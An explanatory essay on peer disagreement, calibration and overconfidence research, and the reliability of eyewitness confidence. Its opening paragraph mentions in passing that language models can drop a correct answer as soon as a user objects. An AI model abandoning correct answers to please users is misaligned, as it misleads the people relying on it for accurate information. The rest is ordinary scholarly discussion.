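# Human Overconfidence and Steadfastness in Disagreement

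## Holding firm, giving way and being well calibrated

Peer disagreement occurs when two people who are equally well placed to answer a question reach different answers. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask what each person should believe after learning of the disagreement. Some think that a person may, at least sometimes, carry on believing exactly as before, while others think that both people ought to become less sure. Psychologists who study how well people's confidence matches their accuracy have found that confidence is often too high. This finding matters to the philosophers' dispute because people who hold firm often do so because they feel sure. The same problem arises in courtrooms, clinics and forecasting tournaments, and lately with language models, which can stick to a wrong answer and can also abandon a right one as soon as a user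 objects.

### Two friends and a restaurant bill

The best-known example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. These two friends have done this many times, and when they disagreed in the past, each was right equally often. Tonight, neither has had more wine than the other, neither is especially tired, and neither felt more or less sure than usual about the sum. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should now treat $43 and $45 as roughly equally likely. He observes in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that even opponents of his general position typically concede this case.

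A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as oneself and about as likely to be right on the question. A conciliatory norm requires moving one's credence towards that of a disagreeing peer, while a steadfast norm permits keeping it, at least sometimes. The most demanding conciliatory position is the equal weight view, which philosophers usually take to mean that a person at 0.7 and a peer at 0.3 should both move to 0.5. They average their credences, not their answers, so nobody at the restaurant should conclude that the share is $44.

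The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes two senses of "peer". In the first, two people are equally likely to judge a question correctly. In the second, they are equally likely to be right if they disagree. The diners are peers in both senses. But someone might think that her friend Taylor is as likely as she is to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and also that if Taylor denied it, the chance that Taylor was wrong would be over 95%. Because she is so sure that the planet is warming, she regards Taylor as a peer only in the first sense.

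Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for the equal weight view by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races by eye and are never told who won. Suppose that at every disagreement one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she had called the race correctly. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect her friend to have made about seventy of the mistakes and would conclude that she was the better judge. Elga finds it absurd that she could reach this conclusion without checking a single result.

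Most people with political, religious or philosophical convictions know of others, apparently just as intelligent and well informed, who disagree with them. If disagreement always required giving way, they would have to suspend judgement on nearly everything they care about. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He answers that people rarely count their opponents on such questions as peers. Ann, who disagrees with Beth about abortion, also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants, so she already expects Beth to be wrong about abortion. In practice, this answer lets people hold firm in many disagreements, but it depends on Ann being right to rank herself above Beth.

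### When confidence counts for something

Christensen argues that a person deciding how seriously to take a dissenter should assess the dissenter's reliability without using the disputed reasoning itself, a requirement called independence. The friend who got $43 may point out that the other has been drinking, but she may not argue that her friend must have made a mistake because the share is $43 and her friend said $45.

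Thomas Kelly, a critic of the requirement, asks how it would handle a disagreement with someone who denies that the Holocaust happened. He doubts that a person who has set aside all her historical evidence has enough left to discount the denier. Defenders can reply with a weaker version, which requires a person to revise her belief only as far as she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Under this version, she need not revise merely because she lacks independent grounds for trusting herself.

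Christensen tests independence on a variant of the restaurant case in which the friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. Here it seems fine to keep one's own answer. Christensen uses a second case to show that high confidence alone does not explain why. A friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. Each ticket carries three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. Another person adds them up mentally, finds no match with the winning number in the newspaper, and is more than 99.9999% confident that the ticket lost. The friend then does the same addition and announces that she has won. If she is not joking, the other person should become much less confident that the ticket lost.

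The cases differ in the kind of reasoning behind the confidence. Checking that a share does not exceed the whole bill is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and the friend who said $450 has presumably not done that check. In the lottery case, both people relied on mental addition, and neither is better at it. Confidence therefore matters insofar as it indicates reliable reasoning. Christensen thinks it typically does, though whether he is right is an empirical question.

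Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one has judged the evidence, such as news that one is short of sleep. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts it with an updated weather forecast, which may require a new opinion about tomorrow without suggesting that the old one was a poor response to what one knew at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed, and where pilots get this sort of calculation right only half the time. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it would be reckless of her to head out over the Pacific. A friend's $45 is also partly higher-order evidence,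 since it gives the other diner a reason to doubt her own arithmetic.

### Two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day

Track records determined who counted as a peer in the restaurant example, but a record can be good in one respect and useless in another. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day. Her colleague says 50% every day.

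A person is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence are true. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain on every wet day and a 0% chance on every dry day is well calibrated, and so is a colleague who says 50% every day. Only the first forecaster's predictions help people decide whether to carry an umbrella. The colleague's forecasts lack resolution, which is how well confidence separates true answers from false ones, regardless of the average level of confidence.

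The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, reflects this difference. It counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, squares the gap between forecast and outcome, and averages the results, so lower is better. The forecaster who is right every day scores 0. The one who always says 50% is off by 0.5 each time and scores 0.25. Foster and Hart show that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast, so it is lower when the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones well.

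A forecaster might also say 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. She separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but gives the wrong percentages, so her refinement score is 0 and her calibration score is 1/16. A calibration curve gives the share of claims that are true at each level of confidence. Hers shows that 75% should become 100% and 25% should become 0%. Replacing a stated confidence with the accuracy recorded for that level is called recalibration. It doesn't help the forecaster who always says 50%, because her percentage is already correct and she doesn't separate wet days from dry ones at all.

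### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence above accuracy. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three things that researchers had often treated as one:

- Overestimation is thinking too highly of one's own performance. A student who believes that he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz, and got three, has overestimated his score.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student thinks that hers was the best score in the class and half the class did better.
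- Overprecision is too much certainty in a belief. Researchers ask for the length of the Nile, say, and for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

The ranges are far too narrow. Moore and Healy report that they contain the truth less than half the time, and Soll, Palley and colleagues report a figure as low as 50% in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*.

Many experiments cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. If a person is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely she is to be right, then being too certain of her answer is the same as overestimating her performance on that question. For disagreement, the distinction between overplacement and the other two is more important. Overplacement distorts people's judgement of who their peers are. For example, Ann may rank herself above Beth without good reason. Overestimation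 and overprecision inflate a person's credence in her own view before the disagreement begins.

### A claim held at 0.9

A small calculation shows how much that inflation can matter. Suppose a person has 0.9 credence in a claim, p. An adviser who is right 80% of the time on such questions has looked into the matter separately and says p is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating credences on new evidence, determines how far the adviser's opinion should shift the person's credence.

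If p is true, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 20% of the time. The probability that p is true and the adviser denies it is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If p is false, the adviser is right, so the probability that p is false and the adviser denies it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Given that the adviser has denied p, the probability that p is true is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. She should be less sure of p than she was, but still think it more likely true than false.

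Now suppose her record shows that the claims she holds at 0.9 are true only 70% of the time. Starting from 0.7, the two products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and p's share is 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. She should switch to the adviser's answer, even though the adviser and her feeling of being sure are the same in both versions.

The tipping point is 0.8, the adviser's accuracy. The adviser is a worse judge than someone who is right 90% of the time but a better judge than someone who is right 70% of the time, so the overconfident person has mistaken a better judge for a worse one. If the two were equally accurate, she would end at exactly 0.5, as Christensen concludes in the restaurant case. In this example she gives the adviser's opinion full weight, and the only issue is which answer she ends up favoring. A strictly steadfast person would stay at 0.9.

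The arithmetic assumes that there are only two options, so that in any disagreement exactly one person is right. The restaurant bill does not fit, since both friends may have slipped. Allowing for that takes some probability away from both answers and leaves the ratio between them as it was. The calculation also assumes that the adviser is equally accurate whether p is true or false, and that the errors are independent, meaning that the adviser is no more likely to slip on the questions where she slips. (This is a statistical relation between two people's mistakes. The independence requirement described earlier is a rule about reasoning.)

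People with the same training may well share their mistakes. With accuracies of 70% and 80% and independent errors, she and the adviser would both be right on 56 questions in 100. If they were both right on 60 instead, she alone would be right on 10 and the adviser alone on 20, and her credence in her own answer after a disagreement should be 0.33 instead of 0.37. Shared errors change how far her credence should shift, but the adviser is still more likely to be right when they disagree, as long as 70% and 80% are the right figures for questions of this sort.

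A more contentious assumption is that she should replace 0.9 with 0.7 in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a similar example from Andy Egan and Adam Elga. A man with a declining memory believes that a student's name is Sarah, then overhears someone call her Kate. The remark lowers his confidence more if he starts at 0.90 than if he starts at 0.99. The entry objects that this only illustrates the familiar point that counterevidence has more effect when the starting probability is lower. That point doesn't explain why news about his memory should have lowered the starting probability at all. Philosophers have proposed formal rules for that step but disagree about them.

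### The challenge to steadfast norms

Put together, these pieces make an argument against holding firm:

1. A steadfast norm lets well-founded confidence stand when a peer disagrees.
2. People apply the norm by consulting their own confidence.
3. That confidence often exceeds their accuracy.
4. So people who follow the norm will often keep errors that the disagreement could have corrected.

Not every defender of steadfastness would accept premise 1 in this form. Jennifer Lackey, for instance, relies partly on the claim that people can know their own alertness and sincerity better than an opponent's.

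Premise 2 is plausible because people often have little else to consult. Christensen imagines taking part in trials of a drug that impairs algebraic reasoning but leaves people feeling as clear-headed as ever. He watches tapes of his earlier sessions and sees himself heatedly defending plainly wrong answers. Someone in that condition will feel that her confidence is well founded even when she questions it. Ordinary overconfidence is milder, but people can also fail to notice it in themselves.

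Premise 3 needs the most care. The narrow ranges for the Nile and similar quantities support it, but Moore and Healy also find that people underestimate their performance on easy tasks, so the premise may hold in only some fields. Resolution, or how well a person's confidence separates her true claims from her false ones, also matters. Someone whose 0.9 claims are true 70% of the time and whose 0.6 claims are true half the time is overconfident and needs to lower her numbers, but she can still use her confidence to judge which claims deserve a stronger defence. If her confidence bore no relation to the truth, she couldn't use it this way, and recalibration would give every claim the same number.

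Overconfidence can also mislead people who follow conciliatory norms. On Elga's version of the equal weight view, a person should ask how likely she would have thought herself to be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement but setting aside her reasoning on the disputed point. Those circumstances include how confident each side felt and how absurd each finds the other's answer. If she wrongly believes that her sense of absurdity is a good guide, she can follow Elga's rule exactly and still dismiss a peer. However, Elga makes the weight of such feelings depend on what she should have expected beforehand. He describes two friends who regularly find each other's answers insane and who have each had to concede about half the time. When they next disagree in this way, neither is justified in favouring her own answer.

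Even if the argument succeeds against some steadfast norm, the norm might survive either as a true standard of rationality or as advice that helps those who follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates an example from Miriam Schoenfield that illustrates the difference. For a person who needs to leave the house at 10:30 and always runs late, leaving at 10:30 is the best plan to carry out, but "leave at 10" may be the best plan to make. Similarly, rationality could permit people to keep their well-founded confidence, even if those who try to follow this standard do worse than those who give way. The four steps above bear directly on the norm as advice. To refute it as a standard of rationality, they would need the further premise that fallible people must be able to apply such a standard successfully, which some defences of steadfastness deny.

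Studies of other people's overconfidence can also affect how confident a reader should be, because they are higher-order evidence for anyone who belongs to the group studied. Christensen mentions a professor who reads that professors vastly overrate their own teaching, and who then has reason to think less well of his own. It is less clear how such a reader should respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt describes a witness who saw a murder at close range, is confident that the killer is number three in the line-up, and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. It seems that she should doubt her identification, but it is hard to say what would justify disregarding the evidence of having seen the man.

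A norm offered as advice has to be compared with the alternatives, and the earlier figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose a person holds 100 claims with 0.9 confidence, and for each one she can consult the adviser who is right 80% of the time. If 90 of the claims are true, she would make 10 errors by keeping them all and 20 by adopting the adviser's answers. If only 70 are true, she would make 30 errors by keeping them all and still only 20 by adopting the adviser's answers.

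## What studies of overconfidence measure

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how often people's confident claims are true, mostly by giving them general-knowledge quizzes. People are often overconfident on these quizzes, but how overconfident they appear depends a good deal on which questions the researchers pick and how they ask about confidence, and appearing overconfident doesn't always mean that someone reasoned badly.

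### The standard experiment

A typical question, from *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, is whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. The participant picks an answer and then says how likely it is to be right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. After many questions, the researchers can draw a calibration curve. If a participant was 80% sure of each of fifty answers and got thirty right, her curve shows 60% accuracy at 80% confidence.

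*Calibration of Probabilities*, by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, reviewed the early experiments, and researchers still cite it for the basic findings. Weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, but most other people were overconfident, and more so on harder tasks. The philosopher Kevin Dorst illustrates the usual gap with people being right 60% of the time when they are 80% confident.

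*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2023) also reports a version of the experiment with 200 Americans. Each saw 20 pairs of cities, drawn at random from the 190 possible pairs of the twenty largest US cities, and said which city in each pair had more people. Their confidence averaged 79.8%, and 68.0% of their answers were right.

### Hard tests and easy tests

Dorst then divided the questions into hard ones, which fewer than 75% of participants answered correctly, and easy ones. On the hard questions, confidence averaged 75.1%, but only 45.2% of answers were right, which is worse than flipping a coin. On the easy questions, confidence averaged 84.7%, but 92.1% of answers were right. The same group was overconfident by about 30 points on the hard questions and underconfident by about 7 on the easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

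*Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) varied the difficulty of a task by changing only how answers were scored. Participants guessed the weights of people in ten photographs. Some earned a point for any guess within 40 pounds of the truth, while others had to come within 3 pounds. In a pretest, about 85% of guesses met the loose standard and about 15% met the strict one. Participants overestimated their own scores by an average of 1.35 points out of ten under the strict standard and underestimated them by an average of 1.93 under the loose one.

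Prims and Moore attribute this to people's imperfect knowledge of how well they did. When a score is close to zero, there is much more room to guess too high than too low. Suppose a participant has only a vague idea of her score, so her estimate always falls halfway between the true score and five out of ten. If she averaged 1.5, she would estimate 3.25, and if she averaged 8.5, she would estimate 6.75. She would look overconfident on the strict test and underconfident on the loose one, although she estimated her score the same way both times.

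She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimates of their scores will lie closer still to the middle. If they fall three-quarters of the way to five, she will put the others at about 4.1 on the strict test and 5.9 on the loose one. She will then think herself worse than average on the strict, harder test and better than average on the loose, easier one. Prims and Moore found this pattern: participants overplaced themselves by 0.38 points on the easy version and underplaced themselves by 0.29 on the hard one. In a disagreement, people are therefore most likely to overrate themselves against a peer on questions that both find easy, where they may well be underestimating their own accuracy.

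Difficulty did not significantly affect overprecision in this experiment. Some researchers consider overprecision the best evidence that people are too sure of themselves, because it appears so reliably when people give their estimates as ranges.

### Asking for a range

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) compared two ways of getting an 80% range. One is to ask for the range directly. The other is to ask for a number that the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding and then, separately, for a number that it has a 90% chance of falling below. The two methods should give the same range, but Dorst and Mandelkern report in an essay on interval estimates that the direct ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and the two-step ranges 57%. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman suspected that making two estimates leads people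 to draw on more of what they know.

Other results suggest that people are less confident in their direct ranges than the stated percentages imply. Dorst and Mandelkern describe one experiment in which 99% ranges were about as wide as 75% ranges. In another, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many contained the truth. The average answer was six. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a similar finding by Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen, whose participants gave their own 90% ranges only about a 50% chance of containing the truth. If someone's 90% ranges contain the truth half the time, and she expects six in ten to do so, she is overconfident by 10 percentage points, not 40.

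Dorst and Mandelkern think that participants treat a request for a range as an everyday question. Someone asked when she will arrive for dinner says "around half past five", because "between five and eight" would be safer but of little use. People are used to giving up some accuracy to be informative, and being asked for a range leads them to do the same, whereas being asked for a single lower limit doesn't, because one number is as informative as another.

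A reader of their essay objected that people are only being asked to widen their ranges when a researcher explicitly asks for 90%, not to use 90% ranges at dinner. Another reader said that participants who understood the request, and who would earn more by being calibrated, would be irrational to keep giving narrow ranges. Dorst replied that such payments are hard to design. If researchers pay for every range that contains the truth, participants should make their ranges enormous. If they pay only when exactly nine out of ten ranges contain the truth, participants can give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one.

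Researchers can avoid this problem by not asking for a range. In a method Haran developed, all the possible values are divided into intervals, and participants give the probability of each. This reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it. Soll and colleagues used the method to ask 594 people about quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Participants could maximise their bonus by reporting their true beliefs, and they could not seem more informative by giving a narrow range. Their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 10 points.

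Soll and colleagues also told about half the participants the median, such as the middle commuting time in the city, which helped them put their estimates in the right place. But the participants who weren't told the median spread their probabilities no more widely than those who were. They had a fairly good sense of how much commuting times vary among workers, and allowed too little for the possibility that they were wrong about the typical commute. So the direct method probably exaggerates how overconfident people are, but some overconfidence remains with a much fairer method.

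### Trick questions

In two-option quizzes, the overconfidence may instead come from the researchers' choice of questions. Many people would say that Seattle has more people than San Jose, because Seattle is better known and better-known cities are usually bigger, but San Jose has more people. A quiz full of such questions would make a sensible rule of thumb seem unreliable.

Suppose the rule gives the right answer for 80% of all pairs of cities, and someone who relies on it is 80% confident each time. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, she would get about 80 right and be well calibrated. But a researcher looking for surprising questions might choose 50 pairs where the rule works and 50 where it fails. The same person would then get 50 right and look overconfident by 30 points, even though her confidence matches the rule's accuracy across all pairs.

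Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, built a theory on this idea. The theory predicts that overconfidence and the hard-easy effect will appear, disappear or reverse depending on how researchers select the questions, and two experiments confirmed its predictions. Gigerenzer and colleagues also predicted and found that people's confidence in single answers differs systematically from their estimates of how many answers they got right overall. The participants who expected only six of their ten 90% ranges to be correct showed a similar difference.

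In response to the objection, later researchers drew their questions at random. Soll and colleagues drew cities from large databases and still found the 10-point gap. Dorst used randomly drawn pairs of cities and found a gap of about 12 points. Random selection prevents researchers from favouring trick questions, but a whole subject can still be misleading. If many Americans have an outdated idea of which cities are large, they will do badly even on a fair sample of questions about cities.

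### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on grammar, logical reasoning and other subjects, and asked them to estimate how well they had done. The students with the lowest scores overestimated their performance the most. Kruger and Dunning thought these students lacked the skill needed both to answer correctly and to judge their own answers. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will break them and fail to notice.

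Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller replied that regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. If self-estimates are only loosely related to scores, the lowest scorers will tend to guess too high and the highest scorers too low. If people also generally think themselves better than average, the low scorers' errors will be larger than the high scorers'. Kruger and Dunning reanalysed their data and answered that regression did not account for the whole pattern.

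Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths set out a psychological version of the regression account in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. A sensible person estimating her test score will combine her impressions of her answers with what she already believed about her ability. Suppose everyone expects to get 12 out of 20 and gives that expectation the same weight as an accurate impression of how they did. Someone who got 4 right will estimate 8, and someone who got 18 right will estimate 15. The low scorer's estimate is further off, even though both reason in the same way and neither is worse at spotting mistakes.

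Jansen and colleagues compared two models in which people use Bayes' rule but sometimes misjudge whether they answered a question correctly. In one, everyone has the same chance of misjudging an answer, while in the other that chance falls as the score rises, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires. The models' predictions differ most for people with very high or very low scores, who are rare, so the researchers aimed for 4,000 participants in each of two studies. After exclusions, they analysed results from 3,515 people in the grammar study and 3,543 in the logical reasoning study. On average, participants got 10.17 out of 20 grammar questions right and thought they had got 12.49. In logical reasoning, they got 9.45 right and thought they had got 10.86.

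In both studies, the model in which low scorers are worse at judging their own answers fitted better. The statistical evidence for it was strong, but the improvement was small. Based on the figures Jansen and colleagues report, the model reduced the total squared error by about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logical reasoning. In the best-fitting grammar model, someone who scores zero misjudges 45% of her answers, and someone with a perfect score still misjudges 35%. Low scorers do seem to have a special difficulty, but nearly everyone had trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones on these tests. Neither model implies that low scorers are irrational, since both describe people who reason correctly from poor impressions.

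### Why reasonable people can score badly

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether a poor calibration curve shows a failure of reasoning. Gigerenzer, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, says most supposed errors of this kind, including overconfidence, break no law of probability. Kahneman and Tversky thought probability judgements should be calibrated, and complained that Gigerenzer seemed unwilling to hold people to any standard. Dorst tries to work out when a poor curve is evidence of bad reasoning.

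A quiz measures how confident people were and how often they were right. To find out whether their confidence was unreasonable, researchers would also need to know how confident people should have been given their evidence. They can't observe this directly, so they use accuracy in its place. Dorst asks when that substitution is justified. He calls people "overconfident" only if they are more confident than their evidence warrants, and "over-calibrated" if their confidence exceeds their accuracy.

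He imagines a set of old coins, each biased to a different degree, with markings that reveal the bias to anyone who can read them. Bianca says she can. Records of many past tosses survive, and for each toss she looks at a drawing of the coin and bets on heads or tails with a stated confidence. If 79% of the bets she makes with 80% confidence are right, that is good evidence that she can read the markings, whereas if only 60% are right, that is evidence that she can't.

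The reasoning works for quizzes too, if two conditions hold. Suppose we take all the answers that a man named Calvin gave with 80% confidence. Dorst's first condition, Deference, is that an observer who knows nothing about these answers except the average confidence that Calvin's evidence justified should give each answer that probability of being right. In symbols, P(*g* | *R* = *x*) = *x*, where *R* is the justified average and *g* is the claim that a given answer is right. The second condition, Independence, is that once the observer knows *R*, learning that some of the answers were wrong doesn't change her probabilities for the rest. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) had already found a related requirement in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*: without feedback, a coherent person can expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the questions as independent.

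Suppose Calvin gave 50 answers with 80% confidence, and the observer initially thinks that *R* is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60 to 99. She then thinks there is a 37.5% chance that *R* is below 75%, which would mean Calvin was substantially too sure. If she learns that only 35 of the 50 answers were right, that chance rises to 78%. So far, this fits what psychologists have always assumed, that a low share of right answers is evidence of overconfidence.

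A problem arises when the observer also learns Calvin's score on the whole test, as researchers almost always do. Calvin didn't know his score when he answered. If he got every question wrong, she shouldn't expect 80% of the answers he was 80% sure of to be right, however well he reasoned. A low score alone isn't evidence that he was too sure, because someone who is too sure usually picks the same answer as a more cautious person with the same evidence. Suppose the low score leads her to expect accuracy 10 percentage points lower than Calvin's evidence would suggest. Then she should expect a reasonable Calvin to get 35 out of 50 right, and when she learns that he did, she should lower the chance that he was substantially too sure from 37.5% to 22%.

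A shorter test shows how this happens. A woman answers 20 unrelated questions. She is 90% confident in ten of her answers and 60% confident in the other ten, exactly as her evidence warrants. On average she will get 15 right, which matches her average confidence of 75%. But about one time in 18 she will get exactly 12 right. When she does, on average 81% of her 90% answers and 39% of her 60% answers will be correct, and she will look overconfident by 15 points even though she judged her evidence perfectly. When she gets 18 right, those averages are 97% and 83%, and she looks underconfident.

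Dorst concludes that researchers should simulate how reasonable people would score on a test of the same difficulty, then compare real people's results with the simulation rather than with perfect calibration. When he did this for the city quiz, the simulated people showed a hard-easy effect too, even though they were perfectly reasonable. Real people did worse than the simulated ones, but by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

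But luck cannot explain everything. If the woman in the example answered 100 questions at each level, her chance of getting 60% or fewer right would be less than one in a million. Dorst also found results that luck could not easily explain. His second simulation, in which people are reasonable on average but their stated confidence varies at random around the right figure, fitted the curves better. But in 8 million runs it produced only 183 scores of 51.5% or lower, and his real participants had scored 45.2% on the hard questions. A third simulation, which dropped Independence and allowed a person's evidence to be misleading about the whole subject, did much better. Dorst warns that he thought of applying it only after seeing the results.

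In the second simulation, people's confidence was reasonable on average, but individual judgments could be far off. The random variation that fitted best had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so the confidence of someone entitled to be 70% confident would land at or beyond one end of the 50–100% scale about two times in five. This matters for disagreement because a person holds firm on one particular claim, and it helps her little that her errors cancel out over hundreds of others.

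Deference is also controversial, because some philosophers think that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If they are right, an observer may accept that Calvin was entitled to be 80% confident without adopting that figure herself. Dorst leaves open whether we could learn anything about rationality from calibration studies if this view is correct.

### Holding firm after seeing the curve

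Dorst's argument is about whether people deserve blame for being overconfident. It doesn't change the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, and the third premise of the challenge to steadfast norms depends only on that gap. Still, the argument gives defenders of steadfastness some support, because if a norm permits people to keep confidence that their evidence supports, more of them may be following it correctly than their calibration curves suggest.

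This defence becomes much weaker once people have seen the calibration curves. Dorst describes Georgie, whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook. She gets a lot wrong but isn't unreasonable, since she had no reason to distrust the book. If someone then shows her that only 60% of the geography answers she was 80% confident in were right, that record becomes part of her evidence. If a peer later disagrees and she stays at 80% because the textbook supports her, she is ignoring that record. Dorst himself regards calibration scores as a great guide to how wrong past judgements were, and so to how people can do better in future.

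How much a person should adjust her confidence depends on her track record. Getting 12 of 20 questions right may just be bad luck, so she shouldn't adjust much because of it. Results from a few hundred randomly chosen questions on the same subject are much stronger evidence. Dorst's participants got 68% of all questions right but only 45.2% of the hard ones. He identified the hard questions by looking at the results, so someone facing a new pair of cities can't tell whether it is a hard one and should use the overall 68%.

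As with the claim held at 0.9, that correction can change whose answer she should prefer. If her adviser is right 75% of the time, she can still favour her own answer if she is right 80% of the time, but not if she is right only 68% of the time.

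## Eyewitness confidence at the first identification and in court

Few people witness more than one serious crime, so an eyewitness usually has no track record. She and the courts must rely on studies of other witnesses, which seem to contradict each other. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined the first 250 cases in which DNA tests cleared someone convicted by a US court. *Convicting with confidence* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) reports that eyewitnesses had identified the wrong person in 190 of those cases, and that virtually all of these eyewitnesses were highly confident at trial. But *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) finds that witnesses who are very sure when they first pick a suspect from a properly run lineup are right about 97% of the time.

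Both findings can be true because they concern confidence at different times. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently told a jury that Ronald Cotton was the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. But when police first showed her his photograph among others, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." She became sure only later, after the police encouraged her.

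### Why the old correlations misled the courts

In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a staged crime and then look at a lineup, usually of six or eight photographs. One person is the suspect and the rest are fillers, people who resemble the culprit but are known to be innocent. Some volunteers see a lineup containing the culprit, and others see one where an innocent suspect replaces him. Each volunteer picks someone or rejects the whole lineup, and says how sure they are.

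Researchers at first summarised the relationship between confidence and accuracy with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Early studies mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.2. In 1995 Siegfried Sporer and colleagues found an average of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone, but many psychologists still described the relationship as weak. Courts listened to them, and in 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

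Peter Juslin and colleagues showed in 1996 that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of a group say they are 70% sure and the other half say they are 80% sure. If exactly 70% of the first half and 80% of the second are right, the correlation is only about 0.12, because the two levels of confidence are so close. This low figure correctly shows that confidence does little to separate right from wrong answers in this group. But a juror listening to a witness who was 80% sure wants to know how often such witnesses are right, which the correlation doesn't measure.

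Wixted and Wells therefore reanalyzed the data to calculate accuracy at each level of confidence. In three of the older experiments, where the average correlation was only 0.37, the least confident witnesses who picked the suspect were right 61.4% of the time and the most confident 97.0%. In fifteen later studies that used a scale from 0 to 100, witnesses who gave a confidence of 0–20 were right 63.7% of the time on average, and those who gave 90–100 were right 97.1%. In each of these later studies, the most confident witnesses were right at least 94.2% of the time.

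These figures leave out everyone who picked a filler, since the police already know that a filler is innocent, and this can make witnesses look much more accurate. Suppose 100 very confident witnesses each pick someone, and 85 of them pick the culprit while 15 pick someone from a lineup that doesn't contain him. In a fair six-person lineup, only about one in six of those 15 will pick the innocent suspect. So about 87.5 witnesses will have picked a suspect, and 85 of them, or 97%, will be right. But only 85% of all the witnesses were right, because most of the mistaken ones picked fillers and weren't counted. In one of the fifteen studies, by Neil Brewer and Wells, witnesses who were 90–100% sure were right 84.9% of the time when the researchers counted filler picks as errors.

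The percentages also depend on how often the police have the right suspect. In most of these experiments, half the lineups contained the culprit. If only a quarter did, and witnesses behaved the same way, the accuracy of confident identifications would fall from 97% to about 92%, and that of hesitant ones from 64% to about 37%.

Real cases are harder to study because nobody knows for certain which suspects are guilty. UC San Diego's *Confidence Counts* describes a study of police lineups in which Wixted and his colleagues estimated accuracy using two mathematical models of recognition memory. Under both models, confident identifications appeared highly reliable and hesitant ones much less so. This supports the laboratory results only to the extent that the models describe real witnesses correctly.

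### What a proper lineup requires

Wixted and Wells use the word "pristine" for a lineup that meets five conditions, which a group of psychologists had recommended in 1998:

1. **The lineup contains only one suspect.** If everyone in it is a suspect, a witness who guesses will always pick one. Thompson first picked Cotton from a set of photographs in which every man was a suspect.
2. **The suspect doesn't stand out.** If the witness described a man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, she is likely to choose him whether or not he is guilty.
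3. **The police warn her that the culprit may not be there.** Witnesses often assume that their job is to find him. In all the misidentification cases that DNA tests have overturned, the right answer was "none of them".
4. **The officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is.** An officer who knows can steer the witness or react to her choice without meaning to.
5. **The officer records her confidence at once.** Nobody has yet had a chance to tell her whether she picked the suspect.

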